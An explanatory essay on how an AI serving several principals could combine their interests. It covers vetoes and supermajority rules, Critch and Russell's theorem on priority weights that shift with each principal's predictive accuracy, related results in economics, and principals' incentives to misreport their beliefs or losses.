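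Trade achieves less when people care about the same things in incompatible ways. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, the two temple builders want the same stones, and neither values much that the other could give in return.

Paying people not to object also gives them a reason to make threats. In one of Forethought's examples, a person who does not care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Whether or not the person threatened pays, they will probably think the world would have been better without the threat. People with decent values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose much of what they own to people who are willing.

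A party with a veto can hold out for payment without threatening anyone. Suppose 100 companies would each gain $1 million from a shared system, but all of them have to agree. One company is happy with the deal but refuses to sign unless the others pay it $2 million. That costs the other 99 about $20,000 each, so they still do well by paying. If 33 companies make the same demand, the remaining 67 owe $66 million in total and keep about $15,000 each. If a 34th joins in, the last 66 owe $68 million, more than the $66 million they stand to gain. The deal then collapses, and all 100 companies lose a system they wanted.

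This can happen without malice. Each company may hold out because it expects the others to, or because it doesn't want to be among those who pay. The AI may be unable to tell a holdout from an airline that really would lose, since both have a reason to exaggerate.

### Allowing some objections

A supermajority threshold, which lets a proposal pass despite a limited number of objections, addresses many of these problems. If 100 principals each have a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal passes 37% of the time under unanimity, 74% if one objection is allowed, and more than 99.9% if five are allowed. If 10,000 principals each have a 0.1% chance of objecting, a proposal passes once in 22,000 attempts under unanimity, but more than 99% of the time if 20 objections are allowed.

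The threshold also takes away a lone holdout's bargaining power. If 95 votes out of 100 are enough, the other companies can ignore one company's demand for $2 million, and holdouts have leverage only if at least six act together. A single person like Gregg also can no longer block every policy.

The drawback of a supermajority rule is that five principals who would really suffer can't stop the other 95. Their losses may be far larger than the majority's gains, because the rule depends on how many principals object, not on how much they would lose. Forethought warns that a majority could ban something it cares little about and a minority values greatly, and a supermajority could do the same to a small enough minority. The proportional veto of Dong and colleagues would give such a minority some protection, but a single person almost none.

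A designer could keep individual vetoes for severe harms, such as death or torture, and use a supermajority for the rest. The airline could then block a policy that threatened to bankrupt it, but it would have to accept a $3 million loss or negotiate compensation. Someone still has to decide which harms are severe and how many objections to tolerate. If the principals must make that decision unanimously, anyone who benefits from a veto can refuse to give it up.

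## Why priorities must shift when principals hold different beliefs

Principals who disagree about facts can find deals that all of them expect to benefit from, whereas principals who want different things may find no policy that all of them accept. For example, two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may agree to bet $100 on the answer solely because each expects to profit. Critch and Russell use this example to introduce their main result, that a Pareto-optimal AI in effect settles bets between its principals. As observations come in, it gives more priority to whichever principal predicted them better.

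### Betting on a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They haven't seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares what colour it is, and each knows the other's tastes and beliefs.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead it gives Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own probabilities. Bob's calculation is the same with the colours swapped, so he expects 27 too. Before they see the cake, both prefer this bet to an even split, although one of them will end up with nothing.

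A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot make this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). None of these values depends on the colour, so the colour can affect the choice only by breaking a tie.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
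|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits the cake or gives Bob everything | 20 at most | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits the cake or gives Alice everything | 20 to 30 | 20 at most |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one of them expects 20 or less, so no fixed weights yield 27 for both. When options tie, the robot could use the cake's colour to choose between them. With a weight of exactly 1/3 for Alice, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Bob would then expect 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 and Alice 0.9 × 20 = 18. This takes some advantage of their disagreement, but Alice never gets more than half a cake.

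The bet is attractive only if the two disagree strongly enough. If each assigns probability p to their own colour, the bet is worth 30p to each. Half a cake is worth 20, two thirds as much as a whole one, so both prefer the bet only when p is above two thirds. At 60%, the bet is worth 18, and both would rather split the cake.

In Critch's earlier version of the story, Alice and Bob agree about the cake but disagree about the robot's sensors, which Alice expects to show a red tint and Bob expects to show a green one. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses the same version. The numbers don't change, because the bet depends only on what the principals expect the robot to observe.

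### A model with two sets of beliefs

The cake example involves one observation and one decision. To cover longer tasks, Critch and Russell use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. For example, a household robot may see that Bob is still in bed at noon without knowing whether he is ill. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's latest action. Each principal has their own POMDP, which contains their beliefs and their utility function.

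| Symbol | Meaning | Can it differ between principals? |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Yes |
| A | The actions open to the AI | No |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | Yes |
| U | The utility of each complete sequence of states | Yes |
| O | The observations the AI might make | No |
| Ω | The probability of each observation, given the state | Yes |
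| n | The number of time steps | No |

The principals have to agree on the actions, the observations and the number of steps, so that any policy that makes sense to one makes sense to the other. They don't have to agree on what states the world can be in, so a believer and an atheist could describe the world in different terms and still share a robot. Utility applies to the whole sequence of states, so it doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for each step.

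The AI remembers everything. At step i its history, hᵢ, consists of all its observations so far and all its earlier actions, and its policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. Principal j also has a probability for each possible first state. For that principal, the probability of a complete course of events is Pⱼ(s₁) multiplied, for every step i, by

Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

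The first factor is the chance of the observation, the second is the chance that the AI takes the action, and the third is the chance of the next state. The second factor is the same for both principals because both know the policy.

### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

The proof starts from the fact that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂ (the Polytope Lemma). Here E₁ and E₂ are the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. We can scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities.

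Finding a Pareto-optimal policy for two principals is the same task as finding the best policy for a single agent in an imaginary problem. Before the AI starts, somebody tosses a weighted coin and never shows the AI the result. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and the AI's goal is Alice's utility. With probability w₂, the world works as Bob believes and the goal is Bob's utility. The AI's expected utility is then w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, which is the sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes.

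Standard results about single agents now apply. One is the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. After any history it can reach, an agent with an optimal policy takes the action that is best from that point on, without regard to what it would have done after some other history. So after a history h, the AI chooses the action a that maximizes

P(coin 1 | h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + P(coin 2 | h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a],

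where E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility Alice's model predicts for Alice, given the history and the action.

The last step is to work out the probabilities of the coin. By Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities change with evidence, P(coin j | h) is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far | actions so far).

The AI's own action probabilities cancel, because they are the same whichever way the coin landed. A principal therefore gets credit for predicting what the AI sees and none for predicting what it does. Putting this into the previous expression gives the theorem. After each history, a Pareto-optimal AI maximizes

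w₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Each principal's priority weight is their initial weight multiplied by the probability their prior gave to the observations so far. The same proof works for any number of principals. Conversely, an AI that starts with strictly positive weights and follows this rule throughout has a Pareto-optimal policy.

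If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio of their weights to 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's, so she gets it. If each is only 60% sure, a red cake still shifts the priorities, but only to a ratio of 3 to 2, so the robot splits the cake as before.

The starting weights still matter, but any ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's between 2:9 and 9:2 leads to the same bet. If Alice starts with a tenth of Bob's weight, a red cake raises the ratio only to 9:10, so the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. This is the policy that gave Alice 18 and Bob 29.

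Alice and Bob both have reason to welcome the shift in advance. If they start with equal weights, Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of ending up with 90% of the total weight and a 10% chance of ending up with 10%, so she expects 82% on average. Bob also expects 82%.

The weights carry over from one decision to the next. Say a second cake arrives the next day, and the utilities of the two cakes add up. Alice and Bob regard its colour as independent of the first, with the same odds as before. If both cakes are red, the ratio reaches 81 to 1 and Alice gets both. If the first is red and the second green, the ratio returns to 1 to 1 and the robot splits the second cake. Under this rule, each of them expects 27.9 from the second cake. If the robot ignored the first cake's colour and repeated the bet, each would expect 27. The first rule does better because when each of them has been right once,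 both prefer sharing the cake to another gamble.

When the principals have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. That probability is then a common factor in both terms and drops out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things that the AI's observations cannot provide evidence about, such as an afterlife. In that case, though, the AI must still calculate each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs, so the result is not quite Harsanyi's formula.

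The theorem requires separate beliefs as well as shifting weights. Suppose Alice thinks a new drug would help her and Bob thinks it would do nothing for him. The AI uses Alice's probabilities to estimate the benefit to Alice and Bob's to estimate the benefit to Bob, and it never averages the two. The AI's own estimate, however good, does not enter the formula unless a principal's prior already treats the AI's findings as reliable evidence. An AI that follows the theorem may therefore give Alice a drug that its own analysis shows to be useless.

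Critch also reads the imaginary coin as a link between facts and values, since either Alice is right about the world and the AI ought to pursue her utility, or Bob is right and it ought to pursue his. Philosophers usually regard this sort of link as a mistake, and Critch calls the coin a fiction. But he suggests that a person who had implicitly combined several outlooks in this way might experience a shift of priorities as finding the answer to a moral question. This suggestion is speculation about psychology, and the proof does not depend on it.

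### What the theorem assumes

The principals must have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. When Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, she should wonder why. If he has looked through the bakery window, she should trust him instead of betting against him. The theorem applies only to the disagreement that remains after each has heard the other's view and no longer wants to change their own.

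That condition is hard to meet when the principals have seen different evidence. Two states negotiating over a shared AI would each have secret intelligence and know that the other did too. Critch suggests that Alice might give up part of her weight in exchange for Bob's information, which would help her choose a policy. He sketches a possible method in which each principal states how their beliefs would depend on the other's, and a calculation is used to find a stable pair of beliefs. But there may be several stable pairs, and he doesn't say how to choose among them.

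The theorem also requires a probability for every sequence of observations the AI might make. In published reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018), two reviewers doubted that real principals could supply these probabilities. People often have only a vague idea of how likely something is, and one reviewer pointed to models that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. The objection seems right for most people and institutions, and small errors can have large effects because they multiply with every observation.

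One of these reviewers also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. Bob might feel this way when the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If he cares about fairness for its own sake, his utility function should include it, and an even split would then be worth more to him than 20. The theorem would still hold, but it would lead to fewer bets. This answers the objection only if the designers can measure how much he cares about fairness.

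The model also assumes that the principals do nothing once the AI has started, and that there is a clear boundary between the AI and the world, which would fail if somebody could copy or simulate the AI. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually go on living in the AI's environment and may keep some control over it, but they leave that case for later work.

### How quickly priorities shift

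The cake produces a large shift at once because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly. Small disagreements can have the same effect if the AI makes enough observations. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the AI watches repeated coin tosses. Alice correctly thinks the chance of heads is 60%, while Bob thinks it is 50%.

Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A typical run of 100 tosses has 60 heads and 40 tails, so the ratio reaches 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. After 500 tosses it is typically about 24,000.

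Bob can be ahead early on by luck. After 100 tosses, he has an 18% chance of being ahead, which happens if the coin lands heads 55 times or fewer. After 500 tosses, the chance is about 1%.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* gives a general formula for how fast the weights shift. With each observation, the logarithm of Alice's weight divided by Bob's grows on average by Bob's relative entropy minus Alice's. Relative entropy measures how far a set of probabilities p is from the true probabilities q. It is the sum, over all possible results, of q × log(q ÷ p), and it is zero when p is correct. Alice's is zero and Bob's is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02, so her relative weight doubles roughly every 34 tosses.

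Bob loses so much because he is certain the coin is fair. He would do far better if his prior left room for doubt. The table shows the typical ratio of Alice's weight to his for three versions of Bob. The first is certain the coin is fair. The second gives a 10% chance to Alice's view and 90% to a fair coin. The third starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely.

| Tosses | Certain of a fair coin | 10% chance that Alice is right | Every bias equally likely |
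|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 24,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 560 million | 10 | 26 |

The second Bob gives Alice's view a 10% chance, so his prior always gives the observations at least a tenth of the probability that hers does, and he can never fall further behind than 10 to 1. The third Bob keeps falling further behind, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. He has to learn the bias from scratch, and he never regains the weight he loses by predicting poorly while he learns.

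A small error in recording someone's beliefs can therefore have large consequences. If Bob really thinks the chance of heads is 55%, the typical ratio after 500 tosses should be about 13 to 1. If the designers record 50% instead, it becomes 24,000 to 1.

The worst mistake a principal can make is to give an event a probability of zero. If Bob is certain the coin cannot land on its edge and it does, his weight falls to zero, and no later correct prediction can restore it. If both principals thought the event impossible, both weights become zero, and the theorem no longer constrains what the AI does.

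How much Bob keeps also depends on the utilities. In the cake example, he gets nothing if his weight is less than half of Alice's. If both have logarithmic utility, as in Drexler's model of abundance, and the AI can divide resources in any proportion, they receive resources in proportion to their weights, so a ratio of 24,000 to 1 leaves Bob with about one part in 24,000. People who fear poverty more would agree to a less unequal division. If each person's utility is minus one divided by what they own, the ratio of their resources is the square root of the ratio of their weights, or about 150 to 1.

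A principal can gain priority just by being less wrong than the others. If the true chance of heads were 65%, Alice's 60% would be closer than Bob's 50%, so she would end up with nearly all the weight. If it were just over 55%, the two would be equally far off in relative entropy. QuantEcon shows that in such a case the shares swing forever between almost everything for one party and almost everything for the other. The theorem allows a shared AI to behave this way, which would be alarming.

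QuantEcon also reports a simulation in which two people have the right model equally often but end up with very unequal shares. The first thinks all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, while the second expects high values and gives low ones very little probability. In each period, a fair coin flip determines which person's distribution generates the next observation. Over 10,000 runs of 100 periods, the first person ended up with 92% of the total on average, because the second lost heavily when a low value came up. The rule rewards principals who spread their probability widely, even if a more confident rival is right just as often.

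### The same rule in economics

One NeurIPS reviewer believed that Desai and colleagues were the first to calculate optimal policies for parties with different models of the world. Economists had arrived at much the same rule decades earlier, in work that Critch and Russell do not cite.

Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups such as partners in an investment. Wilson defines a syndicate as a group that has to make a common decision under uncertainty and will share whatever it earns. Suppose the members are free to share the earnings differently in each state of the world. In a Pareto-optimal arrangement, the product

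weight × probability × marginal utility

is then the same for every member who receives something, where the probability is the one that member gives to the state, and marginal utility is the value to them of a little more money. If Alice's product were higher than Bob's in some state, moving a little money from Bob to Alice in that state would raise the weighted sum.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by the amount a person has, so each member's share is proportional to their weight times the probability they assigned to the outcome, the same product that appears in the control theorem. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility, equal weights, and a cake they could cut anywhere, Alice would get 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one.

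Wilson asked when such a group behaves like a single person with one utility function and one set of probabilities. It does when its members have logarithmic utility, and the group's probability for each state is then a weighted average of theirs. Wilson concluded that when beliefs differ, a group can behave this way only if it uses linear sharing rules, which give each member a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the earnings in each state. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. Linear rules are sufficient, but some groups that share in other ways also behave like one person. Linear rules are necessary only if the group must behave like one person whatever its members believe.

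Critch and Russell's AI always behaves like a single agent, whether or not any sharing rule is linear, because the imaginary coin is part of the problem it solves. The drawback is that its goal, unlike that of Wilson's single person, depends on whose picture of the world is correct.

Wilson also worked out a special case of decisions over time in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), where a group repeatedly decides how much to pay out and acts like one person whose probabilities combine those of its members. Beker and Espino (2007) described the general problem of sharing resources among people with different priors in a form close to the control theorem. In their economy, too, the Pareto-optimal division depends on past events, and they calculate it step by step.

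The closest precedent comes from economists, who have long argued that market competition takes money from traders with bad beliefs and gives it to traders with better ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, tested this argument mathematically by studying Pareto-optimal ways of dividing goods over time. They found that whether a person keeps a share in the long run depends only on the accuracy of their beliefs and on their patience. Their attitude to risk affects only how much they have along the way.

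Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism*, from the same year, shows how this works. In the condition for a Pareto-optimal division, each trader's weight is multiplied by the probability that trader gave to everything that has happened so far. If the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, their shares of total wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would if each trader were a hypothesis. Market prices are then the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

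Patience can make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of their discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs. The discount factor is the value a trader puts on consumption one period from now, as a fraction of the same consumption today. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything. Suppose Alice is right about the coin and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob thinks the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.98. Her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.040, so Bob ends up with everything despite his mistake. A shared AI would produce the same result. In the theorem, patience is part of a principal's utility, so Alice's priority weight would rise, but her stake in the distant future would shrink faster.

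These findings depend on complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. When markets are incomplete, the division of goods may not be Pareto-optimal, and Blume and Easley show that traders with more accurate beliefs may no longer win. A policy that covers every possible history gives an AI's principals something like a complete market, because it can settle a bet on anything the AI might observe.

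Trading in a market also sets the starting weights, whereas the designers of a shared AI would have to choose them. In QuantEcon's example, two people divide one unit of goods each period. The first person owns a random share of it and expects that share to average one half. The second person owns the rest and expects the first person's share to average five sevenths. Trading sets the first person's weight at 10/17, or about 59%, because the second person's high opinion of the first person's property raises its price and makes the first person richer. Each party's weight therefore depends on what it brings to the market and on what the others think that is worth. Principals could negotiate over a shared AI in a similar way if each contributed something with a price, such as chips or data, but this would favour the rich, as markets do.

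### Learners who compete

The most recent extension of this work, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025), studies traders who learn in different ways. They repeatedly divide their wealth among assets, each of which pays out in only one state of the world. To make wealth grow as fast as possible, a trader should divide it in proportion to the probabilities of the states. When all traders do this using their own beliefs, the ratio of two traders' wealth equals their starting ratio multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The priority weights follow the same formula, so the paper's conclusions about who stays rich also apply to who keeps priority with a shared AI.

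A trader's success is measured by regret, which is how far the growth of their log wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of that wealth would have achieved in hindsight. At any moment, the log of the ratio of two traders' wealth equals the difference in their regret plus a constant set by their starting wealth. A trader therefore keeps a share of the market in the long run only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

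This is a much stricter test than computer scientists usually apply. They count a learning method as successful if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero, and good methods achieve this without knowing anything about the world in advance. The best have total regret that grows only with the logarithm of time. Easley and colleagues show that even a learner this good loses everything to a Bayesian who considers a limited list of possibilities that includes the true one, because the Bayesian's expected regret stops growing. The third version of Bob, who thought every bias equally likely, is a learner with logarithmic regret, and the second is a Bayesian with a limited list.

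But the Bayesian can easily lose this advantage. If the truth is missing from its list, its regret grows in proportion to time, and the slower learner ends up with everything. The same happens if the truth is on the list but the Bayesian makes tiny random errors each time it weighs old beliefs against new evidence, even when the errors average out to zero. A principal with a detailed and confident theory of the world may therefore gain priority quickly or lose it for good, while a principal with a vaguer theory risks less and gains less.

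Changing circumstances create a similar danger. Consider a Bayesian who thinks that a coin has either a 60% or a 40% chance of heads. If the chance is 60% for the first 500 tosses, the Bayesian becomes practically certain that it is 60%. If the chance then changes to 40%, it typically takes another 500 tosses to cancel the earlier evidence, and the Bayesian makes bad bets for most of that time.

Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. The first adjusts the Bayesian's calculation so that no possibility on the list becomes too unlikely to recover. Regret then stays bounded when nothing changes and grows only logarithmically when the odds shift among possibilities on the list. The second is for cases where the list may not include the truth. The trader follows the Bayesian method but also simulates a slower, more robust learner, and switches to that learner if the Bayesian method falls too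 far behind.

The principals of a shared AI cannot revise their priors in this way after the AI has started, because the theorem fixes each prior at the beginning. But a prior can include the possibility that the odds will change. Someone who thinks the coin has a 1% chance of switching between 60% and 40% at each toss will usually notice a change within several dozen tosses instead of 500, and will lose far less weight while the evidence builds up.

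## Whether principals will report honestly and keep to the deal

The control theorem describes the best policy when the AI knows its principals' beliefs and the principals don't interfere after it starts. Real principals may misstate their beliefs to gain priority, or try to leave the deal when the AI stops favouring them. Desai and colleagues studied the temptation to leave in a small experiment.

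### An agent on a frozen lake

The experiment uses a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west and earns a reward for reaching a goal square. The lake can be dry or slippery. On a slippery lake, each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

One principal is confident that every move succeeds and wants the agent to reach goal 1. The other believes that moves fail 20% of the time and wants it to reach goal 2. The agent always sees where it is, so it is unsure only about whose model is right. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy with point-based value iteration, a planning method that uses a sample of the beliefs an agent might hold (here, 331).

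The first test put the agent on a lake where moves never fail. The agent headed for goal 2, in the top right corner, but turned down towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplies the confident principal's relative weight by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move happened to fail. The confident principal had given failure a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

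Desai and colleagues then estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each position on the two routes. From each position, they ran 100 simulations using the loser's own model of the lake and the agent's current weights. The cautious principal's expected reward stays high until the agent turns, then drops sharply. The confident principal loses hope at the first slip. This second estimate is a little odd, because it assumes that someone who has just seen a move fail still believes moves can't fail. A sensible person would admit the mistake, but that would not restore any of the weight the agent had stopped giving them.

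The published reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues criticize the experiment as too slight. One reviewer wanted more tests, in settings where the agent cannot see the full state of the world, which the theory is about. Another pointed out that the grid has very few squares and that the agent does no reinforcement learning, because it knows both models in advance and only has to plan. These criticisms are fair. The experiment confirms that the rule can be programmed and that it settles bets as predicted, but no real principals took part, so it doesn't show whether losers would put up with the result.

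### Leaving after a lost bet

Desai and colleagues write that principals who expect little more from the agent "may be tempted to end cooperation". Critch and Russell have a similar reservation about contracts. They think contracts could benefit from open bet-settling, provided the parties still uphold them afterwards.

In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect 27 if they are bound by their bet. If the loser can instead back out of the bet after seeing the cake and get something worth 5, perhaps by grabbing a slice, the robot has to offer the loser at least 5. It can do this by drawing lots so that it splits the cake a quarter of the time and otherwise gives the winner all of it, as long as it serves the cake before anyone can object to the draw. The table shows what each of them expects before seeing the cake.

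| What the loser can get by leaving | Chance that the robot splits the cake | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27 |
| 5 | 25% | 25.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 23.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 20 |

In the last row, the loser can insist on half the cake, so no bet is possible. A unanimity constraint has the same effect if it applies at every step and the fallback is an even split. If the veto applies only at the start, Alice and Bob can bet, but the loser then has to accept a result they would now reject.

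Before the AI starts, both principals have reason to want a strict contract, because each expects to be the one who benefits from it. Once the cake turns out to be red, however, any change in Bob's favour leaves Alice worse off, so she will renegotiate only if he can threaten to leave or to cause damage. Companies can guard against this with deposits and courts. If the principals are two states, no court can hold the loser to the deal, though the shared AI could if it were powerful enough. An AI that powerful would solve the commitment problem, but it would also hold the principals to the consequences of a badly recorded prior.

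### Principals who rule something out

The confident principal on the lake would have readily signed such a contract, because they were sure that moves can't fail and so expected to lose nothing by promising to give up everything if one did. The cautious principal values that promise highly, so a Pareto-optimal deal includes it.

Losing all weight is permanent, and it can also be wasteful. An AI that gives the confident principal no weight has no reason to help them, even when helping would make no one else worse off. For example, it has no reason to cross goal 1 on the way to goal 2, even if the detour would have no downside.

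A small amount of doubt would prevent this. Suppose the confident principal's prior gives each move a 1% chance of failing. One failure then divides their relative weight by 20, and about 14 successes in a row would restore it. If they are right, the doubt reduces their gain only slightly, since eight successes multiply their relative weight by 5.5 instead of 6. Designers could add similar doubt to every prior, but they would have to choose how much, and a principal who really is certain would think it slightly favored the other side.

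### Whether the rule rewards honesty

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought the shifting weights remove the problem of cheating, because principals gain priority when their models predict well and so have an interest in supplying accurate ones. Another reviewer noted, however, that principals may not want to reveal their beliefs.

Neither the paper nor the reviews test the idea, but we can test it with the cake example. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Suppose Bob reports his belief honestly, but Alice claims to think both colours are equally likely.

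If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1. That is above the 2 to 1 she needs for the whole cake, so she gets all of it, as she would have if she had told the truth. If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. Bob's weight is less than twice hers, so the robot splits the cake, whereas an honest Alice would have got nothing. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she had been honest. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 20 he would get if they always shared the cake.

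The table shows what each expects, by their real beliefs, when either may tell the truth or claim 50%.

| Alice claims | Bob claims | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% red | 90% green | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 90% green | 29 | 18 |
| 90% red | 50% | 18 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, but if both lie, neither gains anything from betting. Alice's lie works because Bob puts only 10% on red, so she can beat him there with a little probability and use the rest to protect herself if the cake is green. Any claim between 20% and 55% would work equally well against an honest Bob.

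Adding a second cake doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If Alice and Bob expect two cakes with independent colours, Alice expects 54.9 in total if she is honest and 58.7 if she claims 50% for each cake. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principals know each other's real priors, so Bob would know that Alice was lying.

The reviewer's hope is closer to the truth in a large group. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere and everyone has logarithmic utility, so shares exactly follow weights. If Alice has the same starting weight as an honest Bob, her best claim is 63% red. If she has only 1% of the total weight, and everyone else honestly reports Bob's view, her best claim is 89%, which is almost the truth. Her weight is then too small to affect the total much, so her share in each case is nearly proportional to the probability she claimed. If it were exactly proportional,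 her best claim would be the truth. Two states sharing an AI would be much closer to the first case, where Alice and Bob have equal weight.

### Bets that make honesty pay

Economists and computer scientists have looked for betting rules under which nobody gains by lying. In a wagering mechanism, each person states a probability and puts up a stake, and the mechanism divides the stakes once the result is known. One family of these rules pays people according to how much better their predictions score than other people's. The Brier score, a common measure, is one minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

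Suppose Alice and Bob each stake $100 on the cake. If it is red, Alice scores 0.99 and Bob scores 0.19. Under the simplest rule of this kind, she wins half the difference between their scores times $100, or $40. Both do best by being honest, but Bob has $60 of his stake left. Since each was 90% sure of winning, they would both have liked to bet that money too, so the result isn't Pareto-optimal.

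*The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan, 2017) proves that no deterministic wagering mechanism can have all four of these properties: it is efficient, meaning it leaves no profitable side bets; it gives nobody a reason to lie; nobody expects to lose by taking part; and it needs no outside money. The auction proposed in the paper gives up a little efficiency to keep the other three.

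Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, avoid the impossibility with a lottery. Alice and Bob would receive 140 and 60 tickets instead of $140 and $60, and the holder of the winning ticket would receive the whole $200. They still have an incentive to report honestly, because a better score brings more tickets. The lottery also leaves no unused stake for a side bet, because either of them could lose everything.

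The method assumes that people care only about the average amount they win. That isn't true of Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at two thirds of a whole one. If the robot used this lottery to award the whole cake, Alice would have a 70% chance of getting it if it is red and a 30% chance if it is green. Given her beliefs about the color, her overall chance would be 66%, which is worth 19.8 to her, while half a cake is worth 20. She and Bob would each do slightly better by splitting the cake without betting.

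### Private losses and the veto

Principals can also lie about what they want, and an improvement constraint gives them a reason to exaggerate their losses. In the three-company example, an AI that lets no company expect a loss chooses policy A with 40% probability and policy B with 60%, which leaves the airline with an expected gain of zero. If the airline claims that it would lose 6 under A instead of 3, the AI can give A a probability of at most 25%. The airline's real expected gain rises to 0.75, while the bank's falls from 6.4 to 5.5 and the retailer's from 5.8 to 4.75. As the airline exaggerates more, the probability of B approaches 100%.

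Side payments don't fully solve this. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. They proved that, in general, no rule can ensure that the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more, if the rule must also give both a reason to be honest, let either refuse to take part, and work without an outside subsidy. The theorem applies when either of them might have the higher value.

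The object can instead be consent to a policy. Suppose the bank would gain between nothing and $10 million from a policy, and the airline would lose between nothing and $10 million. Every amount is equally likely, and each company knows only its own figure. The policy is worthwhile when the bank's gain is larger than the airline's loss.

The bank's payment must not depend on its own claim if the bank is to report honestly, so it should pay whatever loss the airline reports. For the same reason, the airline should receive whatever gain the bank reports. If the bank gains $8 million and the airline loses $3 million, the bank pays $3 million and the airline receives $8 million. Somebody else has to supply the missing $5 million, which equals the policy's entire net gain. No rule that keeps both sides honest, respects both vetoes and adopts every worthwhile policy can require a smaller subsidy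 on average.

Without a subsidy, the two companies do best by adopting the policy only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least $2.5 million. About 44% of the worthwhile deals then fail, but these are mostly the smaller ones, so the companies still capture 84% of the possible benefit. The theorem therefore shows that vetoes prevent some worthwhile deals when losses are private, but it doesn't show that bargaining is hopeless.

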